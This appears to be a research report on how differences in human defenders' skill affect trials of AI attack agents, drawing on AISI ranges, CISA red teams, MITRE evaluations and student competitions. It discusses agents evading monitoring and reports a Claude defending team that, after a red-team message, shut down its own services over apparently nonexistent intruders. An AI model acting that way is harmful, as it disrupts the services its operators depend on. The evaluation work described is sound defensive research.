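# Differences in skill among human cyber defenders and their effect on trials of AI attackers

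## What a trial of AI attackers against human defenders measures

In a trial of AI attackers against human defenders, an AI model tries to break into a simulated company network while people watch the network and try to stop it. The organisers want to know how dangerous the model would be if a real intruder used it, or which of two models is more dangerous. Real intruders already use such tools. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reports numerous AI-driven incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the AI tools use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers, but work faster and against more targets.

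The attacker in a trial is an *attack agent*, an AI model with its tools and instructions that tries to break into a network. The *defender* is the person or team that watches the network and responds. A *run* is one attack by one agent against one defender on one network, and a trial is a planned set of runs.

Runs take place on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for exercises and tests. An older and simpler test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text. It is easy to grade because the agent either returns the string or doesn't. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was moving on to ranges. Capture-the-flag challenges mostly consist of a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another,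 and hardly any include realistic monitoring. Ghanem said that "probably the first thing" to check was whether an agent can avoid being caught by a monitoring system.

In a large organisation, a team called the *security operations centre* (SOC) watches for intrusions and responds to them. Its software collects records from laptops, servers and network equipment and compares them with a library of detection rules. When records match a rule, the software issues an *alert*, a warning that something may be wrong. Many alerts have innocent causes, because an administrator running a maintenance script at midnight can look a lot like an intruder. Someone therefore has to decide which alerts point to a real attack and deserve investigation, a task called *alert triage*.

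### One intrusion, from foothold to objective

At 10:00 on a weekday, an employee of a hypothetical company opens a malicious attachment, which lets an attack agent run commands on the employee's laptop. This stage is called the foothold, or initial access. A mail filter or a wary employee could have stopped the attack here. AISI's ranges omit this stage and, according to Ghanem, assume the attacker already has access.

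At 10:05 the agent begins reconnaissance by listing the other machines and accounts on the network. Each query is ordinary, but a good detection rule would flag an accountant's laptop that contacts two hundred machines in a minute. This company has no such rule. At 10:15 the agent extracts an administrator's password from the laptop's memory. Endpoint protection, the security software on each machine, detects unusual activity and raises an alert, which joins several dozen others in a queue.

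At 10:29 the agent logs in to a file server with the stolen password. Moving from machine to machine like this is called lateral movement, and the time between first access and reaching a second machine is the breakout time. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, puts the average breakout time in real attacks at 29 minutes and the fastest on record at 27 seconds. Before breakout, a defender can end the attack by cutting one laptop off the network. After it, the defender has to find every machine and account that the intruder holds, and may have to start again if they miss one.

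An analyst opens the alert at 10:45, looks at what ran on the laptop and concludes that the attack is real. She isolates the laptop at 10:50, spots the strange login to the file server, and by 11:10 has disabled the stolen account and isolated the server. The agent has two stages left, which are to take control of the domain controller (the server that checks everybody's passwords) and then to copy out the company's research files, its objective.

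The example would end differently if the analyst read the alert at 10:45, mistook it for an administrator's routine work and closed it. Nothing else would stop the agent, and it would have the files by lunchtime. The agent is equally capable in both versions, but scoring it only on the outcome would give it opposite marks.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should examine this whole chain of stages, partly because doing so helps defenders see where a defence would do the most good. A human defender could act at most of these stages, but the most prominent tests so far have not included one.

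### Why trials need people on the other side

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help or any deliberately planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test.

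Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a well-defended network with three separately administered parts (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection on the machines. The agents started with network access but no credentials for the company's systems, and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account. But the range had no security operations centre (SOC), and no human or AI system responded to incidents during the runs, which lasted a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

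In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range called The Last Ones. AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would trigger alerts, so it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It promised future ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has a hardened network but still has no people responding to attacks.

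One reason to add defenders is that models are nearing the maximum score on undefended ranges. Once a model wins 12 times out of 12, the range cannot show whether the next model is better, except by its speed or cost. Another reason is that breaking in and going unnoticed are different skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report from an AI security company, gives evasion scores of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that each isolate one skill. Yet Zero Energy separated these two models as completely as a test can. That gap might not vanish against a live SOC, since a more skilful intruder may need fewer noisy attempts and may finish sooner. But there is little reason to assume that it would stay the same size.

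The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test ranges published in June, found that agents triggered honeypots (decoy machines that no honest user has reason to touch) and left warning signs when the range put them under defensive pressure. Both findings predate the Astra models and may already be out of date. Even so, noise does not hurt an agent's results on a range that nobody is monitoring.

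AI systems could replace the human defenders. They are cheaper than people, and an experimenter can reset them between runs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and two different models as defenders, and concluded that the result depended on the scenario and the quality of the defensive actions rather than on whether there was a defender. The attack agents were less stealthy than instructed, so the experiment probably overstates how well the defenders detect attacks. AI defenders are also an imperfect substitute in a trial meant to show how real organisations would fare, because people still make the higher-level decisions there, while software handles detection and routine reactions, according to *BlueSTAR*.

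Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also concluded that evaluations now need active defenders, but warned that such assessments are much more complex and expensive to build and "depend on the skill of the defenders". Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, for example, would take about 185 hours, and a defending team would have to be on duty throughout. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Trials would naturally recruit their defenders from the same people, so they will probably have few defenders, and the skill of each will strongly affect the result.

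### What a trial can record

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the agent reached its objective. This is easy to grade and hard to dispute, but it doesn't count partial progress. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had reached it. By that measure, the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same as a model that couldn't complete a single step. When a defender is present, a failed run also doesn't show whether the agent got stuck or the defender stopped it.

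Organisers can instead record the share of the attack path that the agent completed, which is much more informative. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. But steps are not equally hard, and counting them requires a path laid out in advance. Zero Energy has no planted route, so any fraction there would rest on a judgement about what counts as progress. A step also counts the same whether it triggered no alarms or many. In the invented intrusion above, the agent completed four of six stages. It would have scored the same if it had failed to get into the domain controller while the analyst was away.

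Detection by the defender is a separate record, and organisers have to define it before the trial starts. The endpoint software raised its alert at 10:15 and the analyst recognised an attack at 10:45. Only the second event involves a human defender, but a careless scoring rule would count the first. A yes-or-no record of detection also means little without a count of false alarms, because a defender who calls everything an attack would score well. According to Zorz, Zero Energy had no real users. A SOC on such a range would have an unrealistically easy time, because few harmless events would distract its analysts.

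*Time to detect* is how long after the start of an attack the defender notices it, which is 45 minutes in the example. It distinguishes a defender who catches the agent on the first laptop from one who finds it on the last server. It is undefined for an attack that nobody noticed. If organisers leave those runs out of the average, a team that quickly catches the easy attacks but misses every difficult one will get an excellent score.

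*Time to contain* runs from the start of the attack until the defender has stopped it from spreading, which takes 70 minutes in the example. Of the five outcomes, it comes closest to what an organisation cares about, but it depends on the defender's tools and authority as well as their judgement. An analyst who has to call a manager before isolating a server will be slower than an equally skilled one who doesn't. A defender can also contain an attack quickly by disconnecting the whole company, so the results need to report the damage done by the response separately.

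### Where the spread in results comes from

Whatever outcome the organisers choose will vary from run to run, and they will want to know how much of the variation is due to the agents. Suppose two attack agents each attack three defending teams once, on the same range. The table gives invented times to contain each attack, in minutes. A longer time is better for the attacker.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Team's average |
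|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Team 2 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| Team 3 | 105 | 75 | 90 |
| Agent's average | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the average of the squared distances from the mean. The teams' averages of 30, 60 and 90 minutes are 30, 0 and 30 minutes from the overall mean of 60, so the variance is the average of 900, 0 and 900, which is 600. Variance is in squared minutes, which are hard to interpret, so people usually quote its square root, the *standard deviation*. Here it is about 24.5 minutes, roughly the distance of a typical team from the mean. (When statisticians use a sample to estimate the spread in a larger population, they divide by one less than the number of values, which would give 900 here instead of 600.) The agents' averages are each 5 minutes from the mean, so their variance is 25 and their standard deviation is 5 minutes.

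The 600 is the *between-defender variance*, the part of the spread that arises because some defenders are better than others against every attacker. Agent A's average is 5 minutes above the mean, so one would expect it to last 95 minutes against Team 3 and 65 against Team 2, but it lasted 105 and 55. Team 2 is the only team that contained agent A faster than agent B. These 10-minute differences are part of the *attacker–defender interaction*, the spread that arises because particular defenders do better against particular attackers. Its variance in the table is about 67.

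Variances of this kind are useful, despite being in squared minutes, because they add up. The 25 for the agents, 600 for the teams and 67 for the interaction sum to 692, the variance of all six results. The agents account for less than 4% of this total and the teams for 87%. If the organisers had had time for only two runs, and had sent agent A against Team 1 and agent B against Team 3, they would have recorded 35 minutes for A and 75 for B, and picked the wrong agent as the more dangerous.

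The table does not show how much the results would vary between networks, because all six runs used the same range. Another range might favour the other agent, sometimes by accident. Zorz reports that on Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The other is chance, or *run-to-run variance*, which is the spread that remains when the same agent attacks the same defender again. With one run per pairing, an experimenter can't separate it from the interaction, and Team 2's odd result against agent A may have been luck. Chance can have a large effect even without a defender. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts from the same starting point. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to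 Constantin, about a third of its median time. Repeating each pairing many times would help separate chance from the interaction. An experimenter can restore the agent and the network to their original state before every run, but the defenders will remember the last attack.

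## How far whole defending teams differ against similar attacks

The three invented teams took 30, 60 and 90 minutes on average to contain an attack, a threefold difference. Real teams have faced the same or nearly the same attack in government security tests, commercial evaluations and student competitions, and the gaps between them are often much wider. But the teams usually also differed in their tools, staffing or authority, so only part of each gap reflects skill. Humans ran most of these attacks, sometimes with help from AI.

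### CISA's two red team assessments

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. CISA runs such tests on request. In August 2026 it published an advisory, *A Tale of Two SOCs*, about two tests its red team carried out at the same time with similar methods. CISA did not name the targets, but *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that one was a government organisation and the other a water organisation.

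At the government organisation, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords, and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. These emails gave the team access to four workstations. The team then took over the domain, the central system of accounts and permissions for an organisation's machines, and reached three sensitive business systems and the cloud services, all without being detected. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the red team read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and took screenshots and recorded keystrokes on the SOC's workstations.

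At the water organisation, three employees clicked on malicious links. The SOC isolated their workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Each of these times was shorter than the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

The government organisation never detected the attack, so the two SOCs' detection times cannot be compared as a ratio. The water organisation's three detection times had a mean of about 11 minutes and a standard deviation of about 7. The slowest was ten times the fastest, although the same SOC was responding to the same kind of alert each time. A trial that gave this SOC a single run could have recorded a time of 2 minutes or 20.

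Yet the red team took over the whole domain at both organisations. If CISA had scored only the final objective, the SOC that caught three intrusions within 20 minutes would have tied with the one that caught none. This is partly because of how the test was run. Once the water organisation had shut the red team out, CISA switched to an "assume breach" exercise, in which the organisation's own IT staff ran the red team's malicious program on a chosen machine. The red team then found an unencrypted password for a powerful account and used it to take the domain. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without that help. A real intruder could have kept sending phishing emails until one worked, or might have moved on to an easier target.

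Organisers of a trial of attack agents would face the same choice. If they restart a run after the defender has won, they learn more about the later stages of the attack, but they need to record the early win separately so that the defender gets credit for it.

After the restart, the water organisation's SOC performed less well. ComplianceHub (2026), a blog about security regulation, reports that it isolated a gateway to the systems that control physical equipment and blocked a stolen cloud account after an automatic alert. But it did not stop the red team from taking over the domain or getting into employees' email. The SOC was excellent at one stage of the attack and mediocre at others, and a single score for its skill would not show this difference.

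CISA attributed the difference between the SOCs to people and processes, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Most of the details concern processes. The government organisation's software raised alerts about the red team, but it also raised thousands of false alarms about ordinary business activity, many rated more severe. The organisation had several SOCs with different security software, and none could see what the others saw. Its analysts had no escalation procedures and little authority to act. They examined one genuine alert, from a server that manages software across the network, but couldn't work out who owned the server and closed the alert as a false positive. Of the failures in the advisory, this comes closest to one of individual judgement, but an up-to-date list of server owners might have prevented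 it.

The attacks also differed, as the phishing emails at the government organisation came from a trusted internal address and those at the water organisation came from outside. ComplianceHub also argues that delegation mainly explains how analysts isolated a machine in two minutes, since they must have been free to do it without waiting for approval. If the two groups of analysts had swapped jobs, the water organisation's staff might well have missed the attack on the government network. A cyber range that gives every team the same network, tools and authority would remove this part of the gap.

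The government organisation was not an isolated case. CISA (2023) described an earlier target with a "mature cyber posture" that detected nothing throughout the test, even when the red team tried to provoke a response. Surprise probably contributes to such failures. Some of CISA's assessments begin with a long, unannounced attack (CISA, 2024), whereas the defenders in a trial know that an attack is coming. Complete failures are therefore probably less common in trials than in real organisations.

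### MITRE's tests of managed security services

A fairer comparison would run the same attack against every team on the same kind of network. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, did roughly this in 2022 and 2024, when it tested managed security services, which are companies paid to monitor other organisations' networks. MITRE's staff played both the attacker and the customer.

The attack in 2022 copied the methods of OilRig, a hacking group aligned with the Iranian government. It lasted five days, and the services did not know in advance whom MITRE would imitate or how, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. MITRE divided the attack into 10 steps and 74 techniques, and counted how many techniques each service reported. Shread (2022), in *MSSPs Fare Well in First MITRE Evaluations*, lists the results for 15 services. CrowdStrike reported 73 techniques and Microsoft 70.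 Ten services reported between 58 and 63, CriticalStart reported 56, BlackBerry 45 and Atos 39. (VentureBeat counts 76 techniques instead of 74, but it also has CrowdStrike missing only one.)

As percentages, the scores run from 99% down to 53%. Their mean is about 81% and their standard deviation about 11 percentage points. The ratio of best to worst depends on what one counts, even though the attack and the services are the same:

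| Outcome | Best service | Worst service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with at least one report | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Techniques reported | 73 | 39 | 1.9 |
| Techniques not reported | 1 | 35 | 35 |

Which of these ratios matters depends on what a company needs. The services would be nearly interchangeable for a company that only wants to know whether it has an intruder, because even Atos reported 39 separate signs of one. But if the company also has to clean up afterwards, the 35 techniques that Atos left out would matter much more, since each could be a stolen password or a hidden way back in.

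Two services, BlackBerry and Atos, account for most of the spread. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 11 points to about 6. Someone running a trial with only three of the 15 services, picked at random, would miss both 63% of the time and would probably conclude that services of this kind are much more alike than they are.

Some of the spread is also luck. Suppose that every service had the same skill, and an 81% chance of reporting each technique independently of the others. The standard deviation of their scores would then be

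√(0.81 × 0.19 / 74) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. That is about a sixth of the observed variance for all 15 services, but about half of it without BlackBerry and Atos. The true share could be higher or lower, because the techniques were not independent. BlackBerry, for example, reported none of the five techniques in one step, in which the attackers installed a hidden control program on the mail server. Only repeated attacks on the same service would show how much its score varies by chance.

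Shread also stresses that MITRE measured what the services reported, not what they detected. A service could notice a technique but leave it out because it seemed unimportant or because another part of the report implied it. A terse team would therefore score worse than an equally observant team that reported everything. The services also used their own software, so the scores combine the quality of the analysts with the quality of the product. All of the services had volunteered, and a bad one would have little reason to enter a public test. By some estimates there are about 10,000 such companies, and the spread among all of them is probably wider than 11 points.

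In the 2024 round, MITRE (2024) tested 11 services by imitating two attackers. One was menuPass, a hacking group based in China, and the other was an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV/BlackCat. MITRE scored 43 smaller steps and, for the first time, published each service's mean time to detect. CrowdStrike was the fastest, at 4 minutes (CrowdStrike, 2024). CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #4*, a newsletter from a firm that compares security vendors, puts Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks at about 24 minutes. Bitdefender's *Key Insights From the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations for Managed Services* (2024) gives its own time as 24 minutes and the average as 42. SentinelOne reports taking 47 minutes, nearly 12 times as long as CrowdStrike. Given that average, the remaining six services must have averaged close to an hour.

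So the services differed much more in speed than in the share of the attack that they reported. But SentinelOne objected to MITRE's measure of speed, which stopped the clock when a service notified the customer. SentinelOne argued that detection happens when the software first alerts an analyst, which took 3.3 minutes on average, and that its analysts spent the rest of the time investigating. By this reasoning, a very short time suggests that a service forwards automatic alerts without checking them. SentinelOne had an obvious interest in this argument, but the choice of definition changes its time by a factor of 14, more than the gap between SentinelOne and CrowdStrike. MITRE's definition is more useful for a trial of human defenders, because SentinelOne's mostly measures the software's speed.

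The services also varied widely in how many alerts they sent. Cheyne, in *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK® Evaluations & The Question of How to Measure Quality*, compares SecurityHQ, where he directs the SOC, with its competitors. SecurityHQ sent 200 alerts, while the competitors averaged 483 and one sent 1,119. Yet SecurityHQ detected 33 of the 43 scored steps, close to the competitors' average of 35. Cheyne assumes that a customer needs ten minutes to deal with each alert. At that rate, 1,119 alerts from a five-day test would take more than 23 working days. Sending more alerts did not greatly improve detection either. Bitdefender reported 41 of the 43 steps with 54 emails and 28 alerts on its console.

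The services disagreed just as much about how serious the attack was. SecurityHQ marked 7 alerts as critical and one competitor marked more than 500. Some services marked none, although the attack ended with ransomware encrypting the customer's files. The teams were looking at the same events, and many had noticed similar numbers of steps, so they seem to have differed mainly in how much evidence they wanted before marking an alert as critical.

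SecurityHQ's result also helps separate the effect of the people from that of their tools. SecurityHQ used SentinelOne's software but, according to CyberCompare, did significantly worse than SentinelOne's own team. This is the closest the evaluation came to testing two teams with the same equipment. It isn't a clean test of skill, since a manufacturer's staff know their product best and may set it up differently. MITRE published the configurations in an earlier product evaluation, but not for this evaluation.

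Differences in staffing and effort are harder to adjust for. In *Recovering from a MITRE hangover*, Holland (2024) describes the test from the perspective of Field Effect, the small company he founded and runs. Field Effect had 185 employees, compared with more than 8,000 at CrowdStrike. Holland says that Field Effect staffed the evaluation as it would for an ordinary customer, instead of assigning a hundred people to get a better score. CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search for intruders that the software has missed, worked alongside its regular team.

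Field Effect scored 61% on coverage, less than Holland had expected. He attributes part of this to deliberate choices, such as not monitoring certain software functions because doing so can make customers' programs crash, and part to the wording of its reports. Field Effect once told the customer that an intruder had "compromised" the domain's passwords and that it should reset them. MITRE scored this as not reported, because the report did not say "exfiltrated" or name the stolen file. Holland has a motive to explain away a low score, but the example is specific enough to be convincing. Under a strict scoring rule, teams can appear to differ in skill when they only word their reports differently.

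The evaluation also left out much of a defender's job. The services were not allowed to block anything, so the evaluation could not measure how quickly they contain an attack. CyberCompare adds that the network had only about 15 machines and that normal operations produced no false positives. The opposite conditions, a large network and many false positives, defeated the government organisation in CISA's test. A team that copes well with thousands of distracting alerts could not have shown it, and the gaps between the services might be quite different on a busy network.

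The two rounds hint at how stable the differences are. CrowdStrike had the best coverage in both. Bitdefender was joint tenth of 15 in 2022, covering 81% of techniques, and among the best in 2024, covering 95% of the steps. It may have improved, been better suited to the 2024 attackers, or been lucky. The results cannot show which, because MITRE changed the attack and the scoring between the rounds.

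### Student competitions with AI-assisted attackers

Competitions come closer to a trial of AI attackers, because the defenders can fight back and the attackers can respond. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend copies of the same network against a red team of professionals and volunteers. Each student team must keep its network's services running and complete business tasks, such as writing reports for fictional managers.

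AI models took part on both sides of the western regional final in March 2026. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes it from the red team's perspective. Qweary, a locksmith in their first year of red team work, had built Swarnam, a set of Claude agents that carry out attacks under a human operator's direction. The defenders were eight student teams, who could also use Claude, and a ninth team of 30 to 40 Claude agents fielded by two research fellows at Anthropic.

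The Claude team came fifth out of nine, but it would presumably have placed lower on defence alone. According to Qweary, it was worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running, and it lost more points to the red team. It made up for this with business tasks, for which Qweary believes it submitted more responses than all the other teams combined. The organisers judged more than half of those responses nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. The ranking also does not show how many points separated the teams.

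Even a full list of scores would be hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because the red team did not treat the defenders alike. Its leader raised or lowered the pressure on particular teams during the event. In one attack devised only for the Claude team, the red team sent a message suggesting that it take a closer look at its own services and files. The agents then began shutting down their own services to remove intruders who, in many cases, were apparently not there. Anthropic, which has entered Claude in several such competitions, notes that human attackers can adapt to any weakness in Claude's strategy. This adaptation makes the competition more realistic, but it also makes a team's score depend on how the attackers chose to treat it.

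The regional final also produced an accidental comparison of attackers, because four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used Swarnam and four did not. Qweary calls the difference in output "immense", and personally submitted more than 30 successful attacks for scoring on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event before. The tool probably made some difference, but Qweary created it, gives no totals for the two groups of students, and does not say they were assigned at random. The tool may also have achieved less because some students returned to simpler methods when technical problems interrupted their access to Claude, and because an organiser told the red team after the first day to submit only attacks that were new or especially damaging.

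A bigger problem in measuring Swarnam is that both groups attacked the same teams at the same time and shared what they found. Qweary gave teammates access to machines that Swarnam had broken into, and finished attacks that others had started. So when a student team lost a service, nobody could tell whether the AI tool or the people working without it had caused the loss. The attackers' skill also mattered, since Qweary found that results with Swarnam depended heavily on how familiar the operator was with AI models.

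Ten student teams competed in the national final in April 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a *New York Times* report, describes seven security veterans who spent two days in a Las Vegas hotel suite attacking a network in San Antonio. According to Qweary's *NCCDC Nationals 2026* (2026), the red team had roughly 30 members in all, and Anthropic again entered an all-Claude team. Qweary's own group had the job of attacking one of the strongest student teams.

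Assigning attackers to particular defenders is sensible in a competition, but it makes the scores even harder to interpret. If the best attackers face the best defenders, a strong team may lose as many services as a weak one, and an excellent attacker may look ordinary. A trial that sent agent A only against Team 1 and agent B only against Team 3 would have the same problem.

To compare two attack agents properly, organisers would have to choose a panel of human teams in advance and send both agents against every team, preferably more than once. CISA, MITRE and the student competition did not try to do this. MITRE's design would need the least change, because it already gives many teams the same attack, with the same scoring, on a network MITRE controls. MITRE would need to replace the scripted attack with two AI agents, let the defenders respond, and add enough ordinary activity to make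 the alerts hard to judge.

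## How far individual analysts differ in judging alerts

The security services in MITRE's 2024 evaluation disagreed widely about how many alerts were critical, and individual analysts can disagree just as much. Analysts differ in how well they can tell an attack from a harmless event and in how much evidence they want before they report an attack. Experiments on both have mostly used small groups and simplified tasks, so part of the variation they found is due to chance.

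### One triage decision

Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, describe an open-source web application that imitates alert triage. Its 73 alerts resemble real ones from the authors' university and all concern "impossible travel", in which somebody logs in to one account from two cities within less time than the journey takes. One of them looks like this:

| | Miami | London |
|---|---|---|
| Successful logins in the past 24 hours | 3 | 12 |
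| Failed logins in the past 24 hours | 2 | 0 |
| Type of connection | Mobile network | Ordinary internet provider |

The two logins were 54 minutes apart. The alert also lists a 0% chance that the user was on a VPN, a service that can make somebody appear to be in another city.

Nobody can get from Miami to London in 54 minutes, so the analyst might first suspect a stolen password. She then looks for context. Cry Wolf supplies a "Security Playbook" with typical travel times, a level of concern for each city and some common innocent explanations. Analysts in a real SOC have much more to look through. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to list 13 checks in four stages. The analyst first considers the detection rule, since a vague or outdated rule often raises false alarms. She then checks how often the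 rule has fired before and whether other alerts involve the same machine. Next, she reads the logs to see what the machine did before and after the event. Finally, she looks for evidence of the attack itself, such as an address with a bad reputation or a sign that the break-in succeeded.

Then she has to judge the alert. The Miami alert is harmless, because the user has travelled to London and their phone still connects through its home network. The playbook mentions this possibility near the end, and an analyst who has missed or forgotten that line will probably escalate the alert to a more senior colleague, which wastes some of the colleague's time. Closing an alert that deserves investigation is a worse mistake, because probably nobody else will look at it. One such alert in the set shows logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers.

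Analysts differ even in how they gather context for an alert. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, recorded five junior analysts as they thought aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts looked at logs and other context in 97% of investigations, but at each of the other three kinds of information in only about half. They took a median of four actions per alert, and eight when the alert came from a real attack. One analyst always began investigating an attack alert by reading the detection rule. Another switched between the logs and an address's reputation eight times in one investigation after opening the wrong log.

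### Sensitivity and the response threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates an analyst's ability from their willingness to raise the alarm. It counts a *hit* when the analyst escalates a real attack and a *false alarm* when the analyst escalates a harmless event. (People in SOCs also call the harmless alert itself a false alarm, which can be confusing.)

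The theory assumes that each alert gives the analyst an impression of how suspicious it is, which can be represented as a number. The numbers for harmless events and for attacks each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is higher for attacks. The two distributions overlap because some harmless events look suspicious and some attacks look routine. The distance between the averages is the analyst's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). The analyst escalates an alert if its number is above the *response threshold*.

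Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but d′ follows from the two rates that one can count:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An analyst with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2, and one who guesses has a d′ of 0.

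Take two analysts who both have a d′ of 1.5. A wary analyst accepts false alarms on 20% of harmless events, and a sceptical analyst on only 2%. Rearranging the formula gives their hit rates:

- Wary analyst: z(hit rate) = 1.5 + z(20%) = 1.5 − 0.84 = 0.66, a hit rate of about 75%.
- Sceptical analyst: z(hit rate) = 1.5 + z(2%) = 1.5 − 2.05 = −0.55, a hit rate of about 29%.

If an attack raises n alerts and the analyst judges each independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − hit rate)ⁿ.

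| Alerts raised by the attack | Wary analyst catches it | Sceptical analyst catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 29% |
| 3 | 98% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99% | 97% |

An attack agent that raises three alerts would escape the wary analyst 2% of the time and the sceptical one 36% of the time, although the two are equally good at telling attacks from harmless events. The gap is widest for an agent that raises a single alert and nearly disappears for one that raises ten, so the choice of analyst matters most when the agent is stealthy. The choice could also mislead a trial's organisers about which agent is stealthier, because an agent that raises one alert would escape the wary analyst 25% of the time, while one that raises three would escape the sceptical analyst 36% of the time.

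Neither analyst is necessarily making a mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for the best threshold. One should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should report any event with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being an attack. If one alert in a hundred is real, an event exactly at the wary analyst's threshold has a 1.1% chance of being an attack, and one at the sceptical analyst's threshold has a 6.7% chance. The first threshold is right for somebody who thinks a missed attack is about 86 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second for somebody who thinks it is 14 times as bad. Both views seem reasonable, and a manager might move an analyst from one to the other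 with a single instruction. Trial organisers who tell one team to "report anything odd" and another to "report confirmed incidents" would therefore get different results even if the teams were equally skilled.

The theory also shows why the percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of ability. The wary and sceptical analysts have the same d′, but which of them scores higher depends on how many of the alerts are real. If half are real, the wary analyst would get 77% right and the sceptical one 63%. If one in a hundred is real, the wary analyst would get 80% right and the sceptical one 97%.

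A d′ of 1.5 is plausible for a working analyst. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon Web Services test of AI incident responders, estimates that second-line analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alerts, which implies a d′ of roughly 1.6 to 2.1. The rates come from operational data rather than an experiment, and give only a range for the group.

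### The spread that experiments have found

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment in which 51 people used Cry Wolf to judge 50 impossible-travel alerts each, all with known right answers. Participants came from two computer security courses, computing mailing lists and the IT security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They were randomly assigned to see either 25 real and 25 false alerts or 7 real and 43 false alerts. They did not know the proportion and got no feedback during the main task.

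| | 25 of 50 alerts real (25 people) | 7 of 50 alerts real (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: mean | 78% | 69% |
| Hit rate: standard deviation | 19 points | 25 points |
| Hit rate: lowest to highest | 31% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| All decisions correct: mean | 75% | 76% |
| All decisions correct: lowest to highest | 50% to 92% | 48% to 98% |
| Minutes for the task: mean | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| Minutes for the task: lowest to highest | 8.0 to 21.8 | 11.2 to 31.1 |

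In both groups, the worst participant escalated less than a third of the real alerts and the best escalated all of them. The slowest participant took nearly three times as long as the fastest.

Some of this variation is luck, especially in the second group, where missing one of the 7 real alerts lowers a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. If everyone in that group had had a 69% chance of detecting each real alert, their hit rates would still have had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Luck therefore accounts for half of the observed variance in the second group, and for about a fifth in the first. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points in both groups, which is probably a fairer estimate of how much these people really differed.

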